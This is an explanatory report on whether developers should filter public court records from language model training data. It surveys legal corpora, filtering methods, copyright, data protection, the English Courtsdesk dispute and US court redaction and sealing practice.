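# Should Public Court Records Be Filtered from Language Model Training Data?

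## What court records are and how they enter training data

Court records are the documents that a court produces or receives in a case: the judge's written decision, the papers and exhibits the parties submit, courtroom transcripts, and lists of upcoming hearings. In many countries, much of this material is open to the public. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI legal assistants, learn from large collections of text, and several of the best-documented collections contain millions of court records. Some of these records describe how someone committed a crime, and most name people. The question is whether developers should remove some or all of these records before training a model.

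### Kinds of court record

A judicial opinion, called a judgment in many countries, is the court's own written decision. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) describes opinions as long documents in which judges explain and justify a decision, usually in a more authoritative and less argumentative style than the parties' papers. An opinion typically states the facts, reasons from them and then makes an order. *HKJudge* (2026), a dataset of 4,000 criminal judgments from five levels of court in Hong Kong, uses a similar structure to label each sentence as part of the court's findings, reasoning or ruling. The judgments average 73 sentences, or about 1,630 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads). If a judgment explains how an offender committed the crime, the explanation will mostly be in the findings of fact.

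One case can produce several opinions or none. *VerbCL* (2021), a dataset of quotations in American case law, notes that an appealed case passes through several courts, and that a single court may issue several opinions on it at different dates. One burglary can therefore appear in a collection three times, with the facts retold each time. Many other criminal cases end in a guilty plea and leave no opinion.

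A filing is a document that a party submits. Filings include briefs, which argue one side's position, and in criminal cases the charging papers, which state the prosecution's allegations. Parties attach exhibits such as bank statements, message logs, photographs and expert reports. An exhibit can contain far more detail than any opinion quotes, because the judge needs only the details that matter to the decision. The public file still doesn't contain all the evidence. Filings are kept on a docket, the court's running log of the case, and Henderson and colleagues note that dockets do not generally include evidence that neither party refers to.

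A trial transcript records testimony word for word, which may include an investigator's or an accomplice's account of how a scheme worked, while an appeal transcript records lawyers and judges arguing about law. The court transcripts in the Pile of Law contain legal argument and no witness testimony because they come from oral argument at the US Supreme Court, which hears some 70 to 80 cases a year.

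A hearing list shows which judge will hear each case, in which room and at what time. It contains almost no narrative, but it can put a person's name beside a criminal charge before any court has made a decision in the case.

These documents also differ in how thoroughly anyone has checked them. A judge writes an opinion after hearing both sides, and a higher court can correct it. A filing gives one party's version. The other party may dispute it in a separate document, but the original stays on the docket unchanged. A transcript reliably records what a witness said, but the testimony itself may be wrong.

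Many courts post opinions on their websites for free. Filings in the US federal courts are in PACER, an official system that charges for access, though a free public archive called RECAP has copies of many of them. People often have to order and pay for trial transcripts, and hearing lists may stay online only briefly.

### From court website to training set

Most of the court text in documented training sets has come from a few bulk collections. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, maintains two of them, CourtListener and RECAP. CourtListener gathers opinions from the US Supreme Court, state supreme courts, federal appeal courts, and district and bankruptcy courts, and lets anyone download them in bulk (*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, 2025). The Caselaw Access Project digitised Harvard Law School Library's printed volumes of American case law. *Common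 Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) counts 6,773,632 cases in it, dated from 1658 to 2020.

Dataset builders then have to turn these files into plain text. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) describe the steps in unusual detail in *The KL3M Data Project*. They first store each original file, often a PDF, with a note of its source and legal status. They then extract the text, using character recognition on scanned pages where necessary. Finally, they convert the text into tokens and pack it into files that training software can read quickly. Each stage keeps a link to the one before, so a user can trace a line of training data back to its source document. Few collections allow this tracing, which anyone who later wants to remove a particular record would need.

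Court text appeals to developers largely because American judicial opinions have no copyright. Bommarito and colleagues trace this doctrine from an 1834 Supreme Court case to *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* in 2020. For a developer who wants to avoid lawsuits from publishers, case law is therefore one of the larger bodies of careful English prose that is free to use. Other countries set tighter terms. According to Henderson and colleagues, BAILII, the main free website for British and Irish judgments, forbids users to store them. Bommarito and colleagues report that the United Kingdom's Open Justice Licence restricts computational analysis. In Canada, *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) presents an open dataset as an alternative to CanLII, the country's main free case-law site. The court text in the large open collections is still mostly American.

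The other route is the general web crawl. A crawler follows links from page to page and saves what it finds, and the dataset's builder then strips out menus and advertisements. Opinions on court websites, legal portals and news sites can enter this way without anyone choosing them or labelling them as court records. The amount is hard to estimate. Langlais and colleagues compared their collection, which includes the two American case-law sources, with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb, a cleaned web crawl, and found that fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. They note that crawl pipelines mostly pick up ordinary web pages, while their work concentrated on large sets of PDFs. Courts post many records as PDFs, so a crawl probably catches some opinions and misses most filings, though this is an inference.

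Figures are available for the curated collections. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an early open training set drawn from 22 sources, including FreeLaw, which consists of CourtListener opinions. The *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) reports that FreeLaw holds 3,562,015 documents and excludes dockets because they are broadly administrative. The Pile of Law, a legal collection of about 256GB from 35 sources, also includes statutes, contracts, agency decisions and legal-advice threads from Reddit.

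| Collection | Court records it contains | Size | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Gao and colleagues) | Opinions | 51 GiB | 6.1%, as weighted for training |
| Pile of Law (Henderson and colleagues) | CourtListener opinions | 79 GB | about 31% |
| | CourtListener docket entries and filings | 70 GB | about 27% |
| KL3M (Bommarito and colleagues) | Case law | 16.7 billion tokens | 1.2% |
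| | RECAP filings and documents | 71.3 billion tokens | 5.3% |
| | Dockets | 7.4 billion tokens | 0.5% |
| Common Corpus (Langlais and colleagues) | Caselaw Access Project and CourtListener | 36.4 billion tokens | 1.8% |

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes another open collection, assembled from 30 sources, that contains 6.7 million cases from the same two American projects. The figures in the table are not strictly comparable, since some measure bytes and others tokens, and the two projects may hold some of the same judicial opinions. KL3M contains more than four times as much RECAP material as case law, so a policy written with judges' opinions in mind would miss most of the court text in that collection.

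Commercial models train on far more text than any of these collections holds. Langlais and colleagues put recent publicly documented models, such as DeepSeek v3 and Llama 4, at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. If a developer added all the court text in Common Corpus to a run of that size and used it once, it would make up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the total. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because leading developers do not publish a full breakdown of their training data. A collection's size also doesn't fully show how often its text is used in training, since dataset builders repeat the sources they rate highly. Gao and colleagues, for example, weighted the FreeLaw opinions to be used 1.5 times for every pass over the web pages.

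### Pretraining, retrieval and filtering

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "the court dismissed the", it might assign a high probability to "appeal" and a very low one to "banana". The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more likely. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning. It can sometimes reproduce particular text or facts from the training documents, which researchers call memorisation, although it does not keep a collection of those documents. Later stages train it to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

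In retrieval, by contrast, a search system finds relevant documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model, which reads them and answers. A legal research assistant can retrieve and work with an opinion that was never in its model's training data. Removing court records from pretraining data therefore does not by itself stop a model from reading them on request.

Data filtering means removing material before a model learns from it. Applied to court records, the phrase covers three quite different acts.

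A developer can exclude an entire source, such as CourtListener, from the training data. This is simple, but it removes tax disputes and divorce appeals along with burglary cases. Copies of the same opinions elsewhere on the web stay in unless the developer looks for those too.

A developer can filter out individual documents, usually by scoring each one with a small program called a classifier and discarding those beyond a threshold. Kandpal and colleagues removed documents full of scanning errors this way, and used a pair of classifiers to reduce toxic text. For court records, the classifier would have to recognise the opinions or exhibits that explain a criminal method.

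A developer can also mask passages, keeping the document but blanking out particular words or sentences. Kandpal and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. Henderson and colleagues considered masking names in the Pile of Law but decided against it. Lawyers refer to precedents by the names of the parties, so masking names in a sentence about what Justice Warren wrote in *Brown* would remove both the judge and the case. Some courts also ask anyone who reproduces their records to take care that the copies are accurate.

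### Two reasons to filter, and the argument about methods

There are two main reasons to filter court records. A model might learn from them how people commit crimes and pass that on, or it might repeat painful or damaging facts about the people they name, including defendants, victims and witnesses. Discussions of "sensitive" court data easily conflate these two concerns, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Suppose a judgment explains how a bookkeeper stole from an employer without being noticed. Masking the bookkeeper's name would leave the explanation in the data, and cutting the explanation would leave the name attached to a conviction.

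The harms also arise differently inside the model. A model can expose the bookkeeper only if it has memorized a fact about that person, perhaps from a single document. It can explain the method without having memorized this case, since it may have learned the same pattern from hundreds of similar ones. Removing one record on request might therefore help the bookkeeper without affecting the model's ability to explain embezzlement.

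The argument for filtering on account of criminal methods has five premises.

1. Published court records contain usable procedural detail, meaning information on how someone carried out an act that is specific enough for a reader to follow. A statement that the defendant forged cheques would not count. An account of how the forgeries got past the bank might.
2. A model trained on these records can pass the detail on. The detail has to survive pretraining as something the model can produce, and a user has to be able to get it out despite any training to refuse.
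3. This gives offenders help that they would otherwise lack. The usual term is uplift: the increase in a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task over what other available sources would give. The comparison is with a search engine, a forum or an accomplice, and not with knowing nothing.
4. Filtering removes the help at an acceptable cost. It has to catch the harmful passages, the model must not recover the same knowledge from other text, and what remains must still be good enough for lawyers, researchers and members of the public who use legal AI.
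5. No cheaper measure does as well. The alternatives include training models to refuse, monitoring how people use them, and limiting who can download court records in bulk.

The argument depends on all five premises, and each can be true of some records and false of others. For example, premise 1 might hold for exhibits in fraud trials but not for most appeal opinions, in which case the argument would still support a narrower filter. The argument for protecting the people named in the records doesn't depend on offenders gaining anything, so it could succeed even if every premise about criminal methods were false.

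Any proposal to filter court records faces two quick objections. Henderson and colleagues state versions of both in presenting their own collection, while granting that some sensitive material may have slipped past official scrutiny. The first is that the records are already public, so a model trained on them adds nothing new. This challenges premise 3 of the argument about methods. The second is that the records are already redacted, meaning that particular details were removed before publication, and that courts can seal a document, withholding all of it from the public, when openness would do too much damage. This objection applies most directly to concerns about the people named, because redaction rules deal mainly with identifying details such as birth dates and account numbers. It counts against premise 1 only to the extent that courts also remove descriptions of how a crime was done.

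## Does being public settle the matter?

The argument that anyone may train on court records because they are already public depends on three assumptions, each of which holds for some records in some countries but not for all. The first is that the law lets anyone read a court record. The second is that anyone who may read a record may also copy it in bulk and process it by machine. The third is that a machine can do no harm with the record that a reader couldn't already do.

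### Why courts are open

Courts can imprison people, take away their children and order them to hand over their savings. The oldest reason for opening courts to the public is that outsiders can check this power only if they can see how it is used. Parsonson (2026), in *What are they trying to hide?*, gives the press a large part in this, with reporters telling the public what courts do, explaining their procedures and holding judges to account. In countries such as the United States and England, where earlier decisions bind later courts, another reason is that people can't know the law they live under unless they can read those decisions.

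These reasons apply more strongly to some kinds of record than to others. Publishing opinions lets people learn the law from precedent. Nobody needs a victim's bank statement for that, though a reporter might need it to judge whether a verdict made sense. A hearing list lets people attend a hearing, and it no longer serves that purpose once the hearing is over.

The right to read court records is also narrower than "public" suggests. In *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978), the US Supreme Court recognised a general right to inspect and copy judicial records, but held that judges may refuse when someone wants the files for an improper purpose, such as private spite. In England, Parsonson asked for a judge's findings in an old assault case involving a member of Parliament. Officials declined to release them without a full hearing. Obtaining a 50-word statement took five months and required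 a newspaper's legal team and an outside barrister.

### Practical obscurity

The best-known challenge to the idea that people have no privacy interest in public information is *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1989. A CBS journalist and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal history of a man whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI held such histories, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. It compiled them from police and court records of arrests, charges and convictions around the country. Much of the content was therefore already public somewhere.

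The Court rejected the journalists' argument that nobody has a privacy interest in events already on the public record. It saw a large difference between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". Scattered records had a "practical obscurity", and the person they described had an interest in keeping it.

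The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. It interpreted a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies and not courts, and it gave no one a right to keep a court file hard to find. A training set resembles the clearinghouse because it gathers scattered records in one place, in this case millions of them from many courts. But a rap sheet is a file on one person that an official can look up, and a model has no index of such files. When asked about a defendant, it may repeat a fact from the record, get it wrong or produce nothing about the case.

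The law professor David Ardia applied the idea to online court files in *Privacy and Court Records* (2017). Courts could once leave very sensitive material in their files, from social security numbers to the names of sexual assault victims, because a reader had to visit the courthouse to see it. Online access removes that barrier. Ardia still argues that the First Amendment gives the public a qualified right to records that bear on a court's decision, and that judges cannot close whole categories of them without weighing the particular case. He would require lawyers to keep irrelevant personal details out of their filings, and would let courts limit electronic access to some highly sensitive material as long as people can still read it at the courthouse.

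Defenders of open data reply that the obscurity of court records was a side effect of paper, not a right that any legislature voted for. It also protected people unevenly, since a large employer could pay someone to search the courthouses while a tenant checking on a landlord could not. It made the courts themselves harder to scrutinize, too. Parsonson describes how *The Times* used a searchable archive of magistrates' court records to trace serious defects in electronic tagging that left offenders, some of them violent, untagged for months. No one could have seen that pattern by reading single files.

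This reply counters the claim that people have a right to obscurity, but it is weaker as proof that bulk copying is harmless. Legislators and judges decided what to publish when few people would look, and the effect of their decision changes when looking becomes easy, even if the wording of the rule stays the same. Some of the forgetting was also deliberate. For example, Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 lets many people treat an old conviction as spent after a fixed period.

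The idea applies only partly to criminal methods. The Supreme Court was protecting people's interest in not having their lives assembled from scattered pieces, and that interest doesn't extend to burglary techniques. A similar concern arises if the only accounts of a technique are scattered through thousands of judgments and a model combines them. The fact that the judgments are public doesn't settle whether this happens, because that depends on what else an offender can find.

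### Copyright in judgments

Developers' strongest argument comes from American copyright law. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against Georgia, which had sued a nonprofit for posting the state's annotated legal code online. Georgia claimed copyright in the annotations but not in the statutes. The majority held that officials with authority to make or interpret the law cannot be considered authors, for copyright purposes, of what they write in the course of those duties. For judges, that covers dissents as well as majority opinions.

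The rule covers only what the officials write. Private lawyers write most briefs, and a brief can be copyrighted even when it is on a public docket. In *White v. West Publishing*, a lawyer sued the companies behind Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial legal databases, for including his briefs. A federal court in New York held in 2014 that this was fair use, the exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The case concerned searchable databases, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a decision about training a language model. So a developer has a strong argument that the opinions in CourtListener have no copyright, but a weaker one for the filings in RECAP, which make up most of the court text in at least one large collection.

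In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the copied material was Westlaw's headnotes rather than the judgments themselves. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, written by editors at Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Ross, a start-up building a rival search tool, trained it on some 25,000 question-and-answer memos that a contractor's lawyers had written with the headnotes as a guide. In February 2025 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the federal trial court in Delaware, held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it. He had compared the memos with both the headnotes and the opinions, and for those 2,243 the memo followed the headnote's wording more closely than the opinion's.

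Ross appealed to the Third Circuit on whether the headnotes are original enough for copyright protection and whether the copying was fair use. Both questions matter to publishers who annotate the law, but neither concerns the text of the opinions, which Ross was free to copy. The case is also an imperfect guide to chatbots, because Ross's tool pointed users to existing opinions and did not generate text.

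Copyright protects authors, though, and the people a judgment describes did not write it. A defendant or victim who objects to training needs another legal basis.

### Data protection in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people whether or not it is public. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published its interpretation of that law for AI training in a draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The consultation closed on 30 October, and the law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), did not expect a final version before the end of the year.

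The Board lists public registers among typical scraping sources but does not treat open access as permission. *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines on Web Scraping for Generative AI Training* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Barnea Jaffa Lande, states that public availability alone does not allow a company to collect personal data and reuse it for AI. The draft covers both companies that scrape for themselves and those that obtain a dataset someone else has scraped, so a developer who downloads a ready-made legal collection can't leave the question to whoever built it.

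A company still needs a legal basis, and the Board expects most to rely on "legitimate interest". To do so, the company must have a lawful and specific purpose, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its interest. *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land, describes how the Board would weigh the last condition. The developer's case is stronger if people plainly chose to make the material public themselves, and weaker if they could not reasonably expect the use. Forum users chose, in some sense, to publish their posts, but people charged by the police and witnesses under subpoena did not choose to appear in court records.

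The draft also advises developers to leave out websites that "structurally contain certain types of data". The Board's example, according to PPC Land, is platforms used mainly by minors. *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* (Alston & Bird, 2026) describes the category more broadly, as sites likely to hold personal data about vulnerable people or information that may be sensitive or private. Applying this to a site full of criminal or family judgments is an inference, but a modest one. The draft's advice on accuracy, however, favors using a court's own website, because the Board recommends reliable, official sources over secondary aggregators.

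Article 10 of the GDPR adds a restriction for criminal cases. It allows processing of data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or when the law specifically authorises it, so a legitimate interest is not enough by itself.

For sensitive data that a scraper picks up by accident, the Board borrows from *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine's duties apply within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Some of the people who brought the case wanted Google to remove links to reports of criminal proceedings against them. The standard suits search engines because an operator can drop a link, or move a report of an acquittal above a report of the charge. A developer has no equivalent for a trained model. The Board itself accepts that "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model",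 as quoted by PPC Land. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes such candid admissions but objects that the Board did not always adjust its requirements to match them. For court records, deciding whether to filter them before training therefore matters more than any later request for removal.

### What court publishers allow

Some official publishers' terms distinguish between reading judgments and processing them by machine. Anyone may read judgments for free on Find Case Law, a service run by the UK National Archives. Its standard licence, the *Open Justice Licence v2.0*, excludes "computational analysis" of the judgments, which includes indexing by search engines. The National Archives' guidance page, *When you need permission*, lists AI training on sets of judgments as an example of a use that requires a separate licence.

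This restricts use but does not ban it. The National Archives have published some applicants' plans, including a proposal by the law firm Mishcon de Reya to train small models that extract and classify information, and to release them as open source. Another applicant, Doorda, links court cases to registered companies for compliance checks. The terms are harder to combine with an open dataset, which anyone can take and use, because the National Archives' *Find Case Law transactional licence template* does not let a licensee freely assign or sub-license its rights.

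CanLII, a free Canadian case-law site, sued the AI start-up Caseway in British Columbia in November 2024. It alleged that Caseway had downloaded about 3.5 million records in breach of the site's terms of use, and claimed copyright in its work organising and enhancing the decisions. Caseway publicly argued that court decisions belong to the public. Both could be right, since the words of a judgment may be free to use even if a website's terms forbid downloading them from it in bulk. A developer would then have to get the decisions from the courts.

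France's justice reform law of March 2019 keeps judgments open to the public, with the names of private individuals removed, but restricts one use of them. Article 33 forbids anyone to reuse the identity of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. A company may therefore train a model on French judgments without breaking this article, but may commit an offence if it then uses the model to rank judges by severity.

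So whether a developer is allowed to train on a judgment depends on the country, and may also depend on which website the developer gets it from.

### The Courtsdesk dispute

England has also had a public dispute over what happens when court data reaches an AI company. In 2020, Courtsdesk, a small firm based in Ireland, began a pilot with HM Courts and Tribunals Service, the agency that runs the courts of England and Wales. The firm gave the press a searchable version of the lists and registers of magistrates' courts, which handle most criminal cases. More than 1,500 reporters from 39 outlets used the service, according to Legal Cheek's *Blow for open justice* (2026).

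On 19 November 2025 the agency told Courtsdesk to stop taking data and to delete everything it held. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, defended the decision in the House of Commons on 10 February 2026. She said the company had breached its agreement by passing personal information to an AI company, potentially including the addresses and dates of birth of defendants and victims (Hansard, 2026). She said at least 700 cases were involved. Nobody had reported the matter to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, because the ministry's data officer thought it fell below the threshold. Sackman had asked for that assessment to be reviewed. In a written answer later that month, *Law Reporting* (Sackman, 2026), she said Courtsdesk had also broken its agreement to keep data for no more than six months by building a historic database.

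Courtsdesk gives a different account. Sackman told MPs several times that the company had admitted the breach, but the opposition spokesman Kieran Mullan replied that the company had told him clearly that it had not. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Case*, Courtsdesk's founder, Leahy (2026), describes the AI work as one small test feature. Parsonson reports that the test was an attempt to redact unnecessary information about victims, so the use of AI that ended the service may have been a privacy measure. Leahy also complains that the government's lawyers contradicted their own client. The agency's notice relied on breaches of the pilot agreement, while the lawyers argued that the agreement had expired and the company therefore had no rights to enforce.

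In the House of Lords, a member asked whether a firm that processes data under contract for Courtsdesk counts as a third party under data protection law. According to Hansard's *Court Reporting Data* (2026), the minister Baroness Levitt answered that Courtsdesk had received the data only to share it with bona fide journalists. These positions are compatible, because a contractor can be a lawful processor under the GDPR and still be someone to whom the agreement forbade Courtsdesk to send the data. Without the full terms of the agreement, or a regulator's finding, there is no good way to settle who was right. The ministry did not allege that anyone had trained a model on the records. Sackman complained that the AI company would do "who knows what" with them.

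Courtsdesk decided that it could not afford to challenge the order in court, which Leahy said could cost as much as £150,000. It prepared to delete 4.8 million records on 19 February, but the day before, government lawyers asked it to wait. *Open Justice*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, describes this as a withdrawal of the demand and reports that the ministry was exploring how the service could resume. The archive survived, but at the end of August Parsonson wrote that journalists still could not access it.

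Since April 2026 anyone has been able to read all criminal hearing lists for England and Wales on a government website, free and without registering. Since July, anyone who wants to analyse the published lists by machine has had to apply for a licence. HMCTS (2026) defines computational analysis as bulk processing at a scale that requires a machine, and exempts manual work even when it covers large numbers of records. A panel chaired by a judge decides on applications. The Law Gazette describes a one-year experimental licence, whose holder may not release a product, and a three-year licence for commercial services. Uses that HMCTS considers high risk can get only the experimental licence. Licensees may not share the data with large language models or let search engines index it, according to a summary of Sackman's letter to Parliament's Justice Committee in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence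 from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services* (2026).

The original dispute is weak evidence about public records, because the addresses and dates of birth were never meant for the general public. By Sackman's account, only accredited journalists should have had them. The licence is better evidence, since it covers lists that anyone can open in a browser. A person may read ten thousand of these lists by hand, but a company needs a panel's approval to process them with a script, so permission to read them does not include permission to process them.

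### Should public records be off limits to AI?

One strong argument for filtering public court records is that people do not choose to become defendants, and courts can force victims and witnesses to give evidence. The state publishes what they say so that the public can watch the courts, and training a general-purpose chatbot on their testimony does little to serve that purpose. Another is that a court can seal a file or amend a judgment years later, and updating the version on its website does not change a model already trained on the old one.

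The opposing argument is that the public pays for the courts and has to obey the law, so it should be able to use the law's text with any available tool. Restrictions on bulk use also favour companies that already have large collections, such as the owners of Westlaw and LexisNexis, over researchers and small firms. And when a government decides who may analyse its courts, it can turn down people who would embarrass it. The English agency treats the profiling of judges as high risk, and France makes it a crime. Yet open courts exist to allow scrutiny such as a study of whether a judge sentences one group of defendants more harshly than another. Bulk analysis is also the only way to produce some figures that reflect badly on the English agency itself. Courtsdesk says that 1.6 million criminal hearings went ahead without advance notice to the press, though this is the company's own figure,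 from a dispute in which it had a great deal to lose.

The worry about governments is a good reason to reject a general ban on machine access, but a much weaker reason to reject filtering. When a developer leaves exhibits or family judgments out of its training data, the documents stay on the court's website, where the public can still read them. A right to use a record doesn't oblige a developer to use it, so open justice puts few limits on what a developer may omit. Omitting records may still be a bad choice if it leaves lawyers and their clients with worse tools.

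If a court record is public, a reader could lawfully have seen it. American court opinions are also free of copyright, so a developer may copy their text without the author's permission. But a record's being public does not mean that European data protection law, or the terms of a British or Canadian publisher, permit its use in training. It also does not show that training is harmless to the people named, who have often been protected because few readers took the trouble to look.

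If a judgment describing a criminal method is public, an offender could have found the description there, but this does not show that offenders would have found it without a model's help. Nor does a legal restriction on court records show that the records would help offenders, since the restriction may exist for other reasons. The criteria that Sackman's letter sets for the English panel include open justice, judicial independence, data protection and the avoidance of bias, but not the risk that someone might learn from a court record how to commit a crime.

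## What courts redact, and what models learn about people

Lawyers and courts remove some information from court records before the public sees them, mostly identity numbers, addresses and, in some countries, names. They almost never remove an account of how someone committed a crime. This weakens the second quick objection to filtering, that redaction leaves nothing dangerous for a developer to take out.

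### Redaction in US federal courts

In 2002 Congress told the federal courts to write privacy rules for documents filed electronically, and the rules took effect in December 2007. Civil Rule 5.2 and Criminal Rule 49.1 are written in much the same terms. The Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, which oversees the drafting of procedural rules for the federal courts, describes the current requirements and proposed changes in its *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026).

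| Detail | What a public filing may show now | Proposal for civil and criminal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number or individual taxpayer number | Last four digits | Nothing |
| Employer or adoption taxpayer number | Not covered | Nothing |
| Date of birth | Year | No change |
| Name of a minor | Initials | A pseudonym |
| Financial account number | Last four digits | No change |
| Home address (criminal cases only) | City and state | No change |

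The public can comment until 15 February 2027. The changes will take effect on 1 December 2028 if the courts approve them and Congress doesn't intervene, according to the same committee's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026).

A lawyer who attaches a client's bank statement to a motion must first black out all but the last four digits of the account number. The filing system displays a reminder to redact before the document goes onto the docket. Under the official note to Rule 5.2, redaction is the responsibility of whoever files the document, and the clerk need not review it. If someone later notices an exposed number, the court can replace the document, but a copy may already be in the RECAP archive.

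The rules also exempt the official record of a state court case from redaction and, in criminal cases, arrest and search warrants, charging documents and the affidavits that support them. People who file their own details unredacted waive the protection.

Nothing on the list covers how someone carried out an act. In an embezzlement case, the rules would shorten the account numbers and cut the bookkeeper's address to a city and state, but leave in a full explanation of how the money left the company. Some of the exempt documents are also among the most likely to explain a method. For example, an affidavit supporting a charge has to show why investigators think a crime took place, which often means describing what the suspect did.

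A judge can order further redactions for good cause, which could in principle include a description of a method. But somebody would have to request this, and both sides and the appeal court have reasons to keep the description. Prosecutors need to say what the defendant did in order to prove it, the defence needs to know the allegation to answer it, and an appeal court needs the facts to review the decision. So the objection that the records are already redacted only slightly weakens premise 1, the claim that they contain usable procedural detail.

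### How often redaction fails

The proposed changes stem partly from a 2022 letter in which Senator Ron Wyden told Chief Justice John Roberts that the courts were failing to protect people's data. He cited a study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, which had searched 3.9 million records filed during one month of 2013 and found Social Security numbers in 5,437 of them. He also pointed out that Congress had asked for a report on the privacy rules every two years and had received three in two decades.

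The Center repeated the exercise in April 2024 with 4,681,055 documents from 37 randomly chosen days in 2022. It found 22,391 unredacted Social Security or individual taxpayer numbers, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judiciary Moves to Bolster Privacy Protections in Federal Court Filings* (2026). The numbers belonged to about 8,300 people and appeared in 4,524 documents, or roughly one in a thousand. About 22% of the numbers appeared to fall under an exemption, and another 6% belonged to people without lawyers who had waived the protection. The rest, more than 16,000, should have been redacted.

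A follow-up analysis in November 2024 examined which documents contained the exposed numbers. About half of the documents were tax records, bank statements, payroll records and other financial papers that lawyers had attached to filings. This is why the 2026 proposal says explicitly that the redaction rules cover exhibits. The finding also suggests that a training set of judicial opinions contains far fewer exposed numbers than one with RECAP filings, although the Center did not make that comparison.

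Other identifiers get through more often. In a study finished in January 2026, the Center found an unredacted home address in 2.7% of 10,000 documents drawn at random from criminal cases in the district courts. If the sample is typical, about 13,000 of the 484,203 documents in the full collection contain one. The Center judged that 63% of the addresses broke the rules. Almost all of the exempt ones were in charging papers, warrants and other investigative documents. A companion study found the unredacted name of a minor in at least 0.13% of civil documents, and about half of those instances appeared to be breaches.

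Judges don't always redact either. Claims for disability benefits contain medical histories, and immigration cases can contain accounts of persecution, so the public can read the full files in these cases only at a courthouse. But the opinions are online, and since 2018 a committee of the federal judiciary has suggested that judges use only a first name and last initial in them. The Center sampled thousands of decisions and related documents, and found full names in over two-thirds of those from district courts in Social Security cases and over 90% of those in civil immigration cases. Judges are free to ignore the suggestion, but these results show that a developer can't assume a court has weighed a person's privacy just because a document comes from a court.

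The Justice Department proposed the switch from initials to pseudonyms for minors. It warned that people accused of exploiting children sometimes monitor court filings to identify the children. The new rule would govern what people file, so it would not remove the initials from bulk copies that developers have already downloaded.

### Courts that leave names out

Most American court records name the parties, while German courts publish judgments without any identifying information. Henderson and colleagues compared several legal systems and found broad agreement on a few points, such as protecting children's identities and withholding account and identity numbers, but much less agreement on adults' names. Canadian and Chinese courts usually name the parties in civil cases, as American courts do.

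France's rules are close to Germany's. Its courts must remove the names of private individuals. They must also remove anything else that identifies a person, such as an address or a place of work, if leaving it in would threaten someone's safety or privacy. The Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, uses software to find the names, and its staff check the results.

This protects people much better than the American rules do, but someone has to prepare every judgment before the public can read it, which is one reason courts publish fewer of them. The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann estimated in 2021 that German courts publish only about 1% of their decisions.

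Whether courts redact names makes little difference to how much their judgments reveal about criminal methods. A German judgment can call the defendant "A" and the victim "B" and still explain step by step how A got into B's house.

### Sealing

Sealing removes a whole document, including any description of a method. Courts routinely seal documents while the police are investigating. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, examined cases in which investigators had asked for surveillance and similar orders in three districts in 2006. Between 40% and 47% ended in a sealed order, and he estimated that federal courts issued more than 50,000 such orders that year.

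Courts can also protect an investigative technique from disclosure during a trial. In *United States v. Michaud*, prosecutors refused to reveal the code that the FBI had used to identify visitors to a child-abuse website, and in 2017 they dropped the charges. Such orders protect police methods. They may also cover an offender's technique if the two are hard to separate, but they are rarely issued to keep that technique from other offenders.

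In civil cases, the request for secrecy usually comes from one of the parties. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, carried out the largest study so far of how judges respond to these requests. They had docket data on more than two million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2011, with three years of activity for each. They pulled out every docket entry containing a word beginning with "seal", labelled 2,500 of these by hand, and used the labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They also read more than 600 sealing orders.

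About 3% of all the cases had at least one sealed document, compared with about 10% of those that reached summary judgment, where a party asks the judge to decide without a trial. Judges granted around 90% of requests to seal, and about 15% of experienced judges never refused one.

In theory a judge may seal a record only for a compelling reason, and must explain that reason with specific findings. Only half of the orders the researchers read cited any legal standard, and most of those cited the wrong one, a looser test for keeping documents confidential between the parties. Just 3% contained a specific finding of fact. Most sealed an entire filing, even though redaction is legally preferred when it would be enough.

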